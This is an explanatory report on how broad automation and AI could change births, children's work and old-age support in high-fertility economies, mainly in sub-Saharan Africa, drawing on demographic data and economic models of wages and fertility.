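# Automation, births and old-age support in high-fertility economies

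## Births, work and old age in high-fertility economies

High-fertility economies are countries where the average woman still has about four or more children and most people farm or work informally. Informal workers have no contract, registered employer or social insurance. Most of these countries are in sub-Saharan Africa. Children there commonly help on the family's land or in its trade from an early age, and as adults they support their parents, because few old people have a pension. This work and support give parents a material reason to want several children.

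Broad automation means machines and AI doing a large share of the tasks that people are now paid to do, across many sectors. It could change what children are able to contribute, which might in turn change the number of births, the support of the old, or both. No high-fertility economy has yet gone through it, so every claim about its effects there is inferred from the effects of tractors, public pensions, factory jobs, industrial robots and the growth of cities.

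### How demographers count births

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through one year's birth rates at every age. Statisticians take the birth rate of each age group in that year, multiply it by the years a woman spends in the group, and add up the results. In an invented country the sum might look like this:

| Age of women | Births per woman in the year | Births over five years at that rate |
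|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 20–24 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| 25–29 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 30–34 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| 35–39 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 40–44 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 45–49 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Total fertility rate** | | **5.0** |

The total combines figures for different women, such as the 22-year-olds and 42-year-olds in the table, as if they were one woman at different ages. It can be five even if no real woman had five children on this schedule.

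Completed fertility is the number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. If birth rates in the invented country have been falling for two decades, its 50-year-old women may have had six or seven children each, while the total fertility rate is 5.0. Completed fertility is the more accurate measure of family size, but it is available much later. Women who are 20 in 2026 will not finish their childbearing years until about 2055.

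The two measures also differ when only the timing of births changes. If women in the invented country put off a tenth of one year's births until the next year, the total fertility rate drops to 4.5 and then rises to 5.5, but every woman ends up with the same number of children as before. Geruso and Spears (2026) make this distinction central to their review of low birth rates, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. They find that policies meant to raise births can change the annual figures a good deal while hardly changing how many children women have over their lives. Similarly, a fall in births in the years just after an economic shock, including automation, may be only a delay, and only completed fertility can show whether women had fewer children.

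Replacement level is the total fertility rate at which each generation of women has just enough daughters to replace itself. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need about 205 births to have 100 daughters, or 2.05 each. A few girls die before they can have children, which raises the figure to the usual 2.1. Where one girl in ten dies young, it is about 2.3. Replacement level is therefore higher in poor countries, where more girls die young, than in rich ones, and this difference matters for the world total.

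### Where fertility is still high

The standard international population figures come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which the UN Population Division still listed as the latest edition in October 2026. Our World in Data (2024), which republishes the series, expects the next update in July 2027 and records only one interim change, for Togo.

Voronoi's *Ranked*, a table drawn from that revision, lists total fertility rates for 2025 of 5.9 in Chad, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and 5.8 in Niger and the Central African Republic. Mali follows at 5.4 and Angola at 5.0. Nigeria's rate is lower, between 4 and 4.5, but its size makes it the most important case. It is the most populous country with a rate of 4.0 or higher, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025). About 13 per cent of the world's 237 countries and areas, some thirty,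 have rates that high. Nearly all are in sub-Saharan Africa; the exceptions include Afghanistan, Sudan and Yemen. Joseph Chamie, a former director of the UN Population Division, writes in IPS's *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) that sub-Saharan Africa accounts for about a third of the world's births and should account for nearly 40 per cent by mid-century.

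These numbers are less precise than their decimals suggest. The UN's estimates run to 2023, so the figures for 2025 are projections. Many of these countries also have no complete register of births, so demographers estimate the rates from household surveys and censuses. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) cites a review of 194 countries that put birth registration at 77 per cent and the completeness of the resulting statistics at 63 per cent. The difference of 0.1 between Chad and Niger is therefore too small to be meaningful, though the difference of 1.5 between Chad and Nigeria is large enough to be.

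Not every birth in these countries is planned. The United Nations notes that unintended pregnancies remain common there, and that many women who want to avoid pregnancy use no modern contraception. An economic account of family size can explain only the part of fertility that parents have some control over, though that part is large.

### A decline already under way

High fertility has been growing less common for decades. In 1994, four in ten countries and areas had fertility rates of 4.0 or more births per woman. About a third of that group has since fallen below 2.1, and another third is still above 4.0. The United Nations projects that no country will be above 4.0 by 2054. The global rate fell from around 5 in the 1960s to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024.

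Some economists think fertility has fallen further than the official figures show. In *Terra Incognita*, a working paper first circulated in August 2026, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude that humanity is now probably below replacement for the first time in its history. Their argument rests partly on the arithmetic of child mortality given above. As Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, they put global replacement nearer 2.20 than 2.1, and the world's fertility rate is already about that level. They also argue that recent birth counts keep coming in low, with 37 countries together recording about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. They project that world population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN's central projection has it rising to about 10.3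 billion in the 2080s.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries since 1950, splitting each country's fertility into a component common to all countries and a trend of its own. The common component peaked in 1978, and they find that the separate national trends now pull fertility down. Of these trends, 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. They find the fall mainly in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women.

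"Low- and middle-income" is a wide category, though, and much of it has little in common with Niger. In the middle of the range, Thompson notes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Thailand now has a lower fertility rate than Europe, and Mexico City and Bogotá have lower rates than Tokyo. A shortfall against UN projections also shows up soonest in countries that count births promptly, and most of the poorest countries don't. So the finding is strong evidence that countries don't need high incomes to have small families, but weaker evidence about how fast births are falling in Chad.

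Yamada (2026), in *Sustainability Challenges of Entering Population Decline at Low Income Levels*, compares how wealthy countries were when their fertility rates last fell below 2.1. Today's high-income countries averaged about $26,200 a head at that point, in dollars adjusted for prices, compared with about $10,700 for upper-middle-income countries and $7,400 for lower-middle-income countries. Some of this gap is built into the method, since a country that is still fairly poor cannot have been rich when its rate fell below 2.1, and the last group contains just seven countries. But it is hard to attribute such a large gap to that alone, and several populous countries were just above 2.1 in 2023, including Bangladesh at 2.16 and Myanmar at 2.12. The low-income economies were still far above it, with a mean of 4.55.

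Why births fall at such different incomes is disputed. Yamada points to girls' schooling, lower child mortality, urbanization and foreign support for family planning. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) finds that, after allowing for income, a country is more likely to begin its decline once geographically and culturally close countries have done so, which suggests that people partly learn to have small families from their neighbours. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick hold that none of the usual explanations fits the pattern. They conjecture that the cause is "modernity itself", because a society of large organizations and formal credentials makes it harder to have a third child and easier to remain childless. A comment in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* points instead to birth control, which in practice reached people long after it was invented. Gobbi,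 Hannusch and Rossi, who review the role of family institutions, conclude that no single factor explains every transition, or even one transition from start to finish.

Everyone in this dispute can explain the decline so far without broad automation, so any effect of automation should be measured against the existing trend. Suppose a country with a fertility rate of 5.0 births per woman today is on course to reach 4.0 by 2040. If automation arrives in the meantime and the rate in 2040 is 3.7, automation has lowered it by 0.3 and the existing trend by 1.0. If the rate is 4.2, automation has slowed the decline. Such effects would be hard to detect. From the mid-2030s, as Our World in Data explains, the UN's high and low scenarios lie half a birth per woman above and below its central one, so an automation effect of 0.3 would fall within that range.

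Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick set out their expectations for each region, then add that all of this "could change with AI or shifts in population composition", but they do not explore the possibility further.

Births are still rising in high-fertility economies even though fertility rates are falling. In the countries where the United Nations expects fertility to stay above 2.1 births per woman until at least 2054, the number of women of childbearing age will grow by 86 per cent over the three decades to that year. Annual births there should keep rising until 2066, to 21 per cent above their 2024 level. Many of the people who would be young workers if broad automation arrived in the 2040s are already alive, as are the parents who will rely on them. Many of those parents have finished having children, so automation cannot change the size of their families, whatever it does to later births.

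### How people work and grow old

Statistics on work and family life in these countries are less precise than those on births, so the figures here are approximate. About half of workers in sub-Saharan Africa are in agriculture. The share is well above half in Niger and Chad and lower in Nigeria, where trade and services employ more people. Most farms are small, rely on family labour and grow at least part of the household's food.

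Informal work is even more common. The International Labour Organization estimates that between eight and nine of every ten workers in the region are informal, counting farmers. Outside farming, they run market stalls, drive motorcycle taxis, sew clothes, do building work by the day or work as domestic servants. Their earnings vary from day to day. They have no employer to dismiss them, and a machine that could do their work would affect them differently from a factory worker or a clerk.

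More than one in five children in sub-Saharan Africa are in child labour, which the International Labour Organization and UNICEF define as work that is hazardous, takes too many hours, or is done by a child who is too young for it. Most of it is farm work, and most of it is unpaid work for the child's own family. The definition excludes lighter tasks, such as fetching water, herding a few goats after school, or minding a younger brother so that the mother can go to the field. These tasks also have value to a household, and minding younger siblings makes it easier for parents to have another baby.

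Most old people in the region live with relatives, very often a grown child, and around one in ten lives alone. Sharing a house does not always mean that the old person receives support, since a grandmother may own the house or be raising the grandchildren. A son who has left for the city may also send home more money than the son who stayed contributes.

Well under a third of people above retirement age in sub-Saharan Africa receive a pension, and in Niger, Chad and Nigeria the proportion is roughly one in ten or less. Coverage is low largely because ordinary pension schemes collect contributions from wages through employers, which excludes nearly everyone except civil servants and the staff of larger firms. A social pension is a public payment to old people that does not depend on past contributions, so it can reach those whom ordinary schemes exclude. South Africa, Namibia and Botswana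 pay one to most of their old people. None of the three is a high-fertility economy, but this alone does not show that pensions reduce births.

Children give their parents work, later support and enjoyment. The work ranges from herding and weeding to minding the stall. The later support includes money, food, a room and nursing in illness. Economists count affection, company, standing among the neighbours and the continuation of the family's name as enjoyment. Parents also have to pay for food, clothing and school fees, and mothers lose hours they could have spent earning. The economic value of children is what parents gain from the work and later support, less these costs.

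Of the reasons parents have children, automation most directly affects the work children do and the support they later give their parents, because both depend on what a child's labour is worth, now or in thirty years. Parents' enjoyment of their children doesn't depend on wages in this way. Parents in rich countries get almost no useful labour from their children and mostly retire on pensions, but they still commonly have one or two children.

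## How automation could reach economies of farmers and informal workers

Grown children can support their parents only from their own earnings, so the effect of automation on families depends first on its effect on earnings. Economists who study this divide each job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for it, which is called the displacement effect. The machine also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and employers need more people for the remaining tasks, which is called the productivity effect. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) adds a reinstatement effect, the demand for people to do new tasks, such as repairing the machines.

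A diesel mill in a village has the first two effects. Women who used to pound grain for a fee lose that work. Flour becomes cheaper, so people buy more of it, and the traders who carry and sell it have more work.

### Why machines raise some earnings and lower others

Which effect is larger depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines, a measure of how readily firms swap one for the other. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 2 per cent more machines per worker. The elasticity is low between an ordinary tractor and its driver, because neither is much use without the other, but very high between a driverless tractor and a driver.

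Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, works out the balance for an economy that produces with labour, AI capital and ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles. If AI capital grows by 1 per cent while hours of work and ordinary capital stay the same, the percentage change in the wage is

(1 − α)s − ρs

The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. The weight of ordinary capital in production is α, and s is AI's share of the income that AI and labour earn between them. The last symbol, ρ, equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Yango sets α at 0.33 and σ at 2, and s comes out at 0.206. A 10 per cent increase in AI capital then raises output by 1.38 per cent and the wage by 0.35 per cent. The other rows of this table apply the same formula, with the same α and s, to other elasticities:

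| Elasticity (σ) | Productivity effect | Displacement effect | Change in the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.38% | 0 | +1.38% |
| 2 | +1.38% | −1.03% | +0.35% |
| 5 | +1.38% | −1.65% | −0.27% |
| Perfect substitutes | +1.38% | −2.06% | −0.68% |

The wage falls once the elasticity σ is above 1/α, which is about 3 when α, the weight of ordinary capital, is 0.33. Yango considers an elasticity that high implausible, because most estimates for capital in general lie between 0.4 and 0.7 and even the high ones reach only about 1.3. But most of that capital needs people to run it, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. Under broad automation many machines would work without people, so the elasticity could be far higher than it has been. The threshold would also be lower if α were higher. With an α of 0.5, wages would start to fall at an elasticity of 2.

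Yango models a closed economy, with the United States in mind, so the people who lose work and the people who gain from cheaper production live in the same country. With trade, they can live in different countries. When a bank in Texas replaces a call centre in Manila with software, workers in Manila lose their jobs while the savings go to Texas.

Most workers in high-fertility economies also have no employer, so they earn what customers pay them, minus their costs. A tailor can lose income because imported clothes get cheaper, or because former clerks buy sewing machines and compete with her. The World Bank notes that automation can even lower a country's overall productivity if it pushes people into less productive sectors.

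### Farms, offices, factories and money from abroad

Farmers are getting advice from AI before they get AI-driven machinery. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, identifies crop diseases from a photograph of a leaf. The World Bank reports that it is more accurate than extension officers, the advisers governments send to farms. Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so users don't need a smartphone or the ability to read. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts helped farmers make better decisions about what to produce and where to invest.

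These tools leave the digging and weeding to the family, so they should raise earnings per hour of farm work with little displacement, unless so many farmers harvest more that the local price drops. But the gains may not reach the poorest. When small-business owners in Kenya got an AI adviser through WhatsApp, results improved for businesses that were already doing well and worsened for weaker ones, whose owners more often followed generic advice that did not suit their businesses.

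Cheaper machines would affect farms differently, because a weeding robot or a driverless tractor replaces farm labor directly. The nearest precedent is the ordinary tractor, whose effect on children's work is known from several countries.

The clearest signs of displacement so far are in office and online work. Call centres and similar outsourced services employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. On one large online freelance platform, the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, with the steepest fall in occupations that AI can easily replace. In India, monthly job postings fell in the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI, especially for entry-level workers. The World Bank calls the wider evidence on outsourcing mixed, since some studies suggest that AI could increase it by making outsourced workers more productive, while others find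 no measurable effect.

Few people in Niger or Chad do such work, but formal jobs of any kind are scarce in Africa. According to a World Bank estimate in AfricaBusiness.com's *Africa’s AI Productivity Push Needs a Talent-Pipeline Strategy* (2026), the continent creates about 3 million formal jobs a year, while 10 to 12 million young people start looking for work. If AI removed 300,000 of those jobs, it would directly affect at most 3 per cent of the newcomers, but it would eliminate a tenth of the new formal jobs. Many parents pay school fees so that their children can get such jobs.

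Export manufacturing is a third route. Many countries have grown richer by using cheap labour to make clothes, toys and electronics for export, and robots can erode that advantage even if wages in poor countries never rise. Suppose that sewing a shirt by hand costs $1 in a poor country and $15 in a rich one, and that shipping and delay add $2.50 to the imported shirt. The import costs $3.50, far less than the shirt sewn in the rich country. Now suppose a machine does nine-tenths of the sewing and costs $1.50 per shirt in either country. The rich country can make the shirt for $3.00. The imported shirt still costs $3.50 if sewn by hand, or $4.10 if made with the same machine, because it has to be shipped either way.

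The World Bank warns that smarter robots could make it harder for some countries to create factory jobs in this way. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, in *From predictions to practice*, similarly warn that automation and reshoring, the return of production to rich countries, could undermine growth through exports. Both warnings concern possible effects rather than factories already lost. The result would be early deindustrialization, in which manufacturing's share of jobs starts to fall while a country is still poor, before reaching the levels once seen in Europe or East Asia. This pattern began before AI, and in countries with hardly any factories it would mostly mean that new ones aren't built, which is much harder to observe than closures.

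Finally, automation abroad could reduce remittances, the money that migrants send home. A Malian family with a son who cleans offices in Paris depends on demand for cleaners in France. If robots took over that work, the family would lose income even if no work in its village was automated. Several sons in the same trade could lose their jobs at the same time. National figures on how many jobs AI could affect leave out this loss because they count each job in the country where it is done.

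### How many jobs are exposed to AI

An exposure index estimates the share of jobs whose tasks AI could do or help with. Researchers list the tasks in each occupation, and experts or a language model score how well AI could perform each one. For one common index, the scorers judge whether a language model could do the task as well as a person in less than half the time. The researchers combine the task scores for each occupation and apply the result to the number of people who work in it.

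According to AfricaBusiness.com, the International Labour Organization's 2025 index shows that 34 per cent of employment in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income countries is exposed to generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. These figures include jobs with any degree of exposure, whether AI would replace the worker or help. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) separates the two effects, reporting that automation puts 14.2 per cent of jobs at risk in high-income countries and 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income countries. The shares of jobs that AI could make more productive are much closer, at 18.7 and 16.2 per cent.

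Use differs far more between rich and poor countries than exposure does. In April 2025 nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. The World Bank puts the gap in use at 36 to 1 and the gap in exposure at only 3 to 1. The data probably overstate use in rich countries, where one person may connect from several devices, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

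Even the low figures for poor countries may be too high. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) used surveys of workers' skills and found that people in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks than people in the same occupations elsewhere. For example, an accounts clerk who mostly copies figures into a ledger does different work from one who analyses them, though both have the same job title. But the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reporting on the same study, notes that workers whose jobs AI could automate are often online already, while those it could help often lack reliable internet. Job losses could therefore arrive before the gains.

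All these indices measure exposure to software. A farmer scores low because a language model cannot hoe a field, but the score does not indicate when a robot will be able to. The scores are also based on current occupations and on the AI available at the time of scoring. A much stronger system could do tasks that scored low in 2025 and make robots cheaper to design. The World Bank itself lists the spread of AI to manual tasks among the factors that will determine AI's effect on developing countries. The 11 per cent is therefore not a forecast of job losses, which could be higher.

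### What slows adoption

A machine has to cost less than the labour it replaces, and workers in high-fertility economies earn very little. Suppose a weeding robot costs $3,000 a year to own and run and does the work of 600 days of hand weeding. It would replace $60,000 of labour where a day's farm work costs $100, but only $1,800 where a day costs $3. At the lower wage, farmers would have no financial reason to buy it unless its annual cost fell by more than 40 per cent. The cost would have to fall further on family farms, where relatives do the weeding and replacing them saves no cash.

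Small plots also make it harder to keep the robot busy. If a family's farm needs 40 days of weeding a year, fifteen such farms would have to share it. An owner could hire it out from farm to farm, as tractor owners do, but the weeds come up on all fifteen farms in the same few weeks. Credit is another obstacle, since at 30 per cent interest a $5,000 machine costs $1,500 a year in interest alone.

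Poor access to electricity and the internet could also limit automation. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Farmers' homes are probably no better served. Worldwide, about 2.2 billion people are still offline.

Software avoids many of these obstacles. The World Bank reports that between 2022 and 2024, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT shrank from 540 billion parameters to 3.8 billion (parameters are the numbers that store what a model has learned). A model of that size can run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection. The price of output of the same quality fell from about $20 in 2022 to a few cents by 2024. A farmer who already has a suitable phone can therefore use AI advice long before a robot would be worth buying, and a foreign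 client can replace a freelancer in Lagos with AI without investing anything in Nigeria.

Businesses in poor countries are already adopting such tools. In a World Bank survey of India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of small firms used an AI chatbot, and in Nigeria 21 per cent of firms that keep their records mainly by hand used AI in some form. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers and left out farming. More than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, so the survey is a poor guide to AI use among market traders and smallholders.

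Slow adoption also lowers growth forecasts. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year in developing countries and from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in advanced ones. These estimates assume current rates of adoption, so they are a poor guide to the effects of broad automation.

### Young workers and the pace of automation

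Plentiful young workers help keep wages low, so high fertility may itself delay automation. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a shortage of young workers speeds automation up. In its model, machines mainly replace young workers, so when young workers become scarce, labour-saving technology becomes more profitable and firms adopt more of it. Total output can even rise if technology responds strongly enough to make up for the missing workers.

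The economists compared birth rates in 107 countries in 1950 with the growth of output per adult between 1970 and 2020, when those babies were of working age. One birth fewer per 100 people in 1950 was associated with output per adult that was 23 log points, or about 26 per cent, higher by 2020. One birth per 100 people is a large difference, given that the gap between the United States and Mexico in 1950 was 1.6. Using more starting years, the economists estimated the effect at 22 log points 40 years after the births and 29 after 60 years. Countries with lower birth rates also produced more labour-saving patents, as the model predicts.

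The cross-country result is fragile, however. When Acemoglu and colleagues control for schooling, urbanization and continent together, the estimate falls from 23 log points to 4 (standard error 12), which is indistinguishable from zero. When they split the half-century in two and allow each country its own trend, the estimate falls from 22 to 9, also indistinguishable from zero. They argue that two observations per country are too few for this test, and that their results for local labour markets within the United States weaken much less.

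They also used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effects of a shortage of young workers from those of a shortage of people. As MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) explains, those killed in the military were mainly young men, while civilian deaths changed the age structure little. Countries with more military deaths later had higher incomes per head, and countries with more civilian deaths had lower ones. This fits the theory, but many of the countries that lost the most civilians were also occupied and had their cities destroyed, which could itself have reduced later incomes.

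Two earlier findings that Acemoglu and colleagues cite bear more directly on the decision to buy a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries adopt industrial robots faster, especially in industries that rely on young and middle-aged workers. Clemens and colleagues found that farms mechanized more when limits on immigration reduced the supply of labour. The economics newsletter Noahpinion objects that fewer people also means fewer customers, which weakens the reason to buy machines, and that larger markets can speed up invention. This objection is serious where firms invent new technology, but it matters less for high-fertility economies, which import most of their machines and have to decide whether to use them in place of cheap labour.

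The theory therefore implies that these economies will automate late. AfricaBusiness.com reports that the World Bank expects more than 600 million people to join sub-Saharan Africa's working-age population by 2050. Employers with so many applicants have little reason to replace workers with machines. This is an inference from countries where young labour became scarcer, and it would not hold if the price of machines fell steeply enough.

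Abundant labour in Africa does not delay automation elsewhere, so export jobs could disappear well before African employers automate. China's working-age population could fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100, and MIT describes the country as the world leader in developing and adopting robots. Chinese factories with robots can make the goods that African factories might have exported, and Chinese firms can later sell the robots abroad.

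The same theory complicates any comparison between countries. South Korea has many robots and very few births, but if a shortage of young workers encourages firms to buy robots, low fertility may be a cause of the robots rather than a result.

### Four scenarios

These routes lead to different outcomes for families. Four scenarios cover the main outcomes, and they differ in where the machines work, what happens to ordinary people's earnings, and whether people receive public payments. Public payments here are regular cash from the government that does not depend on work or past contributions, such as a social pension or a grant to every household.

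| Scenario | Where the change happens | Earnings of most workers | New public payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools that raise earnings | On farms and in small businesses at home | Rise | None |
| Automation abroad | In foreign factories and offices | Fall or stagnate for people who depend on exports, outsourced services or remittances; change little for others | None |
| Automation at home without public payments | Across most sectors at home | Fall, or disappear for many | None |
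| Automation at home with public payments | Across most sectors at home | Fall, or disappear for many | Large enough for an old person to live on |

In the first scenario, the productivity effect dominates. People still do the work, but they earn more from it because they have better advice, forecasts or equipment. Cheap farm machines also fit this scenario if the family that uses them ends up earning more.

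Automation abroad changes work at home little, but it removes some of the ways people leave farming and informal trade. It mainly hurts people who have some schooling or relatives overseas.

The two scenarios of automation at home assume broad automation with an elasticity high enough that the net effect is to displace workers. Only one thing differs between the scenarios, the payments, so any difference in outcomes is due to them. The payments could be funded by sources such as taxes on the machines' output, revenue from oil or minerals, or transfers from other countries. Taxing the machines' output would be hardest where foreign companies own them and can book the profits elsewhere.

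A country could also go through several of these in turn, or two at once. Nigerian farmers could earn more with AI advice in the same years that Nigerian graduates lose online work to foreign software.

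## Why the economic value of children affects how many parents have

Automation can change the number of births only by changing something parents respond to, such as what a child costs them or will later earn. Most economic work on this starts from a model that the American economist Gary Becker proposed in 1960, in which parents weigh children against other things they could have. Parents don't make this calculation explicitly, but the model helps to work out which changes would raise or lower births.

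### Wages and the time cost of children

Hannusch and Yum (2026), in *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice*, set out a simple version in which children cost only time. A parent divides her time between raising children and earning, and she chooses this number of children:

n* = (1 − θ)φ(1 + c̄/w)

She puts a weight of θ, a number between 0 and 1, on consumption (food, clothes and other goods) and a weight of 1 − θ on children. She could raise φ children if she did nothing else, and she would earn w if she did nothing but work. Hannusch and Yum call c̄ subsistence consumption. In the model it adds to what the wage buys, so it acts like goods the family has without earning them, such as vegetables from its own garden.

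Take a θ of 0.8, a φ of 10 and a c̄ worth $600 a year (all invented). A woman who could earn $400 a year then has

n* = 0.2 × 10 × (1 + 600/400) = 5 children,

and a woman who could earn $1,200 has

n* = 0.2 × 10 × (1 + 600/1,200) = 3 children.

Each child takes a tenth of the mother's time. This time cost is $40 a year for the first woman and $120 for the second. The higher wage also lets the second woman afford more children, which is the income effect. If c̄ were zero, the two effects would cancel and both women would have two children. With c̄ at $600, tripling the wage triples the cost of a child but raises total resources only from $1,000 to $1,800, so the second woman has fewer children than the first.

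The result depends on adding c̄. In a growth model later in the same chapter, Hannusch and Yum assume instead that parents must first use their earnings to cover a minimum level of consumption. The last bracket then becomes (1 − c̄/w), which rises with the wage. With a minimum of $200 and the other numbers unchanged, the poorer woman would have one child and the richer woman 1.7. In theory, then, higher earnings could raise or lower births among very poor people, depending on whether time or food limits them more.

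Richer parents have had fewer children in some times and places and more in others. In the United States, richer families had fewer children in every generation of women that Hannusch and Yum show, from those born around 1828 to those born around 1948. *Differential Fertility, Human Capital, and Development* (Vogl, 2013) uses survey data from 48 developing countries and finds that children from larger families had richer parents before 1960 but poorer parents by the end of the century. About half of this reversal was associated with rising education in the parents' generation, and Vogl's explanation is that skills had begun to pay better. The reversal did not follow changes in national income or in women's work.

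Hackman and Hruschka, in *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, point to a problem with such comparisons. Wealth allows a family to feed more children, but wealthy families often also have access to good jobs, so they lose more earnings when they take time to raise children. A farmer with ten cows and a shopkeeper with a bank account may be equally rich but want very different numbers of children. An increase in wealth from better harvests could therefore affect births differently from an equal increase from office work.

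### Schooling and the number of children

Parents also spend money on their children, above all on school. If s is what they spend on each child and c is their own consumption, Hannusch and Yum's budget comes to

c + n(w/φ + s) = w

The bracket is the full cost of one child, which is the parent's time, w/φ, plus schooling, s. Because the number of children, n, multiplies s, having more children makes it more expensive to raise spending on each one. Spending $10 more per child costs a mother of five $50 and a mother of three $30. Spending more on each child's schooling also makes a further child more expensive. If a child takes $40 of a mother's time and she spends $10 on each child's schooling, a further child costs her $50 instead of $40. Economists call this the quantity-quality trade-off, where "quality" means what parents invest in each child.

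In this model, parents spend more on each child and have fewer children when the returns to schooling rise, and they do the reverse when those returns fall. Suppose parents in Lagos pay for secondary school mainly because it leads to clerical jobs, and software takes over those jobs. Parents would then have less reason to spend so much on each child, and this effect alone would lead them to have more children. The theory gives only the direction of the effect, so evidence is needed to establish how strongly African parents respond to the returns to schooling.

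### Adding children's work

Neither equation includes the work that children do, but it is easy to add. If a child's help is worth k a year on average, the net cost of the child falls from w/φ to w/φ − k, and the number of children becomes

n* = (1 − θ)(w + c̄) / (w/φ − k)

When k is zero, this equation is the same as the first. If k is $8, a child costs a woman who could earn $400 a year $32 instead of $40, and such women have 6.25 children on average instead of 5. The same $8 of help has little effect on women who could earn $1,200, who have 3.2 children on average instead of 3.

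A machine that did the children's tasks would undo both changes, cutting births by a fifth in the poor household and about a sixteenth in the richer one. The sizes of these effects come from invented numbers, but the difference between the two households does not depend on them, because where parents' wages are low, a small amount of help from a child covers a large part of the cost of raising that child.

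As k approaches $40, the net cost of a child approaches zero and the formula gives an ever larger number of children. At that point only biology, custom or the parents' health would limit family size.

### Five ways automation could change births

Automation could change how many children parents have by affecting children's work, the earnings of grown children, and wages, schooling and income. The table shows the direction of each effect when everything else stays the same.

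| What changes | How automation could change it | Births if it falls | Births if it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of children's work | Machines weed, carry or herd in their place | Fewer | More |
| Earnings of grown children | Software or robots take jobs, or better tools raise pay | Fewer, unless parents have more children to make up the total | More |
| Parents' own wage | The same, for the present generation of workers | More, unless food is the tighter limit | Fewer, unless food is the tighter limit |
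| Returns to schooling | Clerical jobs disappear, or skilled work pays better | More | Fewer |
| Household income, with wages unchanged | Cheaper goods, or public payments | Fewer | More |

Most kinds of automation would change more than one row. A cheap weeding machine replaces some of the children's work, but it also lowers the wage of any mother who used to weed for her neighbours. In the invented poor household, losing the children's help reduces the number of children from 6.25 to 5. If the mother's wage also fell from $400 to about $280, she would give up less income to care for each child, and the number would return to 6.25. Births would fall overall if her wage dropped by less than this, and rise if it dropped by more.

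In the model, a public grant of $100 a year has the same effect as $100 more of c̄, and it raises the number of children in the poor household from 5 to 5.5 if the children do no work. A pension of the same size is also income, but it reduces the parents' need for help from their children later in life. Payments that cost the government the same amount could therefore raise or lower births, depending on the age at which people get them.

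### Caldwell's theory of wealth flows

The demographer John Caldwell made the best-known attempt to explain high fertility by the economic value of children. *Toward a restatement of demographic transition theory* (1976) divides societies, apart from those in transition, into two kinds according to their wealth flows, the net lifetime transfers of goods, money and work between parents and children. In one kind, parents gain materially from every additional child, so they are best off economically with as many as possible. In the other, every child is a net expense, so they are best off with few or none. Caldwell argued that parents behave rationally in both, and that fertility falls when the net flow shifts to run from parents to children.

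Caldwell stated the first half of this very broadly, arguing that wealth flowed from children to parents in nearly all traditional societies. In the equation above, k plus later support would exceed the cost of the child. The theory appealed to people working on population policy because it explained why parents might ignore advice to have small families, which would be bad advice if large families were profitable.

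The claim can also be partly tested, because researchers can record what people of each age produce and consume. In *Intergenerational Relations and the Elderly*, the economic demographer Ronald Lee (1997) compares the average age at which people in a society produce things with the average age at which they consume them. If the average sack of maize is produced by a 35-year-old and eaten by a 25-year-old, goods flow from older to younger people across a gap of ten years. If the population is neither growing nor shrinking, the size of the flow is this gap multiplied by average consumption. With consumption of $500 a year, the average person would give $5,000 more than they receive over the rest of their life.

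### What the measurements found

Lee applied this method to data on several societies without large public transfers, and in all of them goods flowed downwards, from older to younger people. Some of the data came from Kaplan's *Evolutionary and wealth flows theories of fertility* (1994), which recorded food production and consumption in three groups in the Amazon basin that lived by hunting, gathering and gardening. Adults there produced more than they ate even in old age, and passed the surplus to their children and grandchildren. In five other Amazonian societies, in rural Côte d'Ivoire and in a set of estimates for peasant farmers in poor countries generally, old people consumed more than they produced. But they received less than parents had earlier spent on children, so the lifetime flow still ran downwards.

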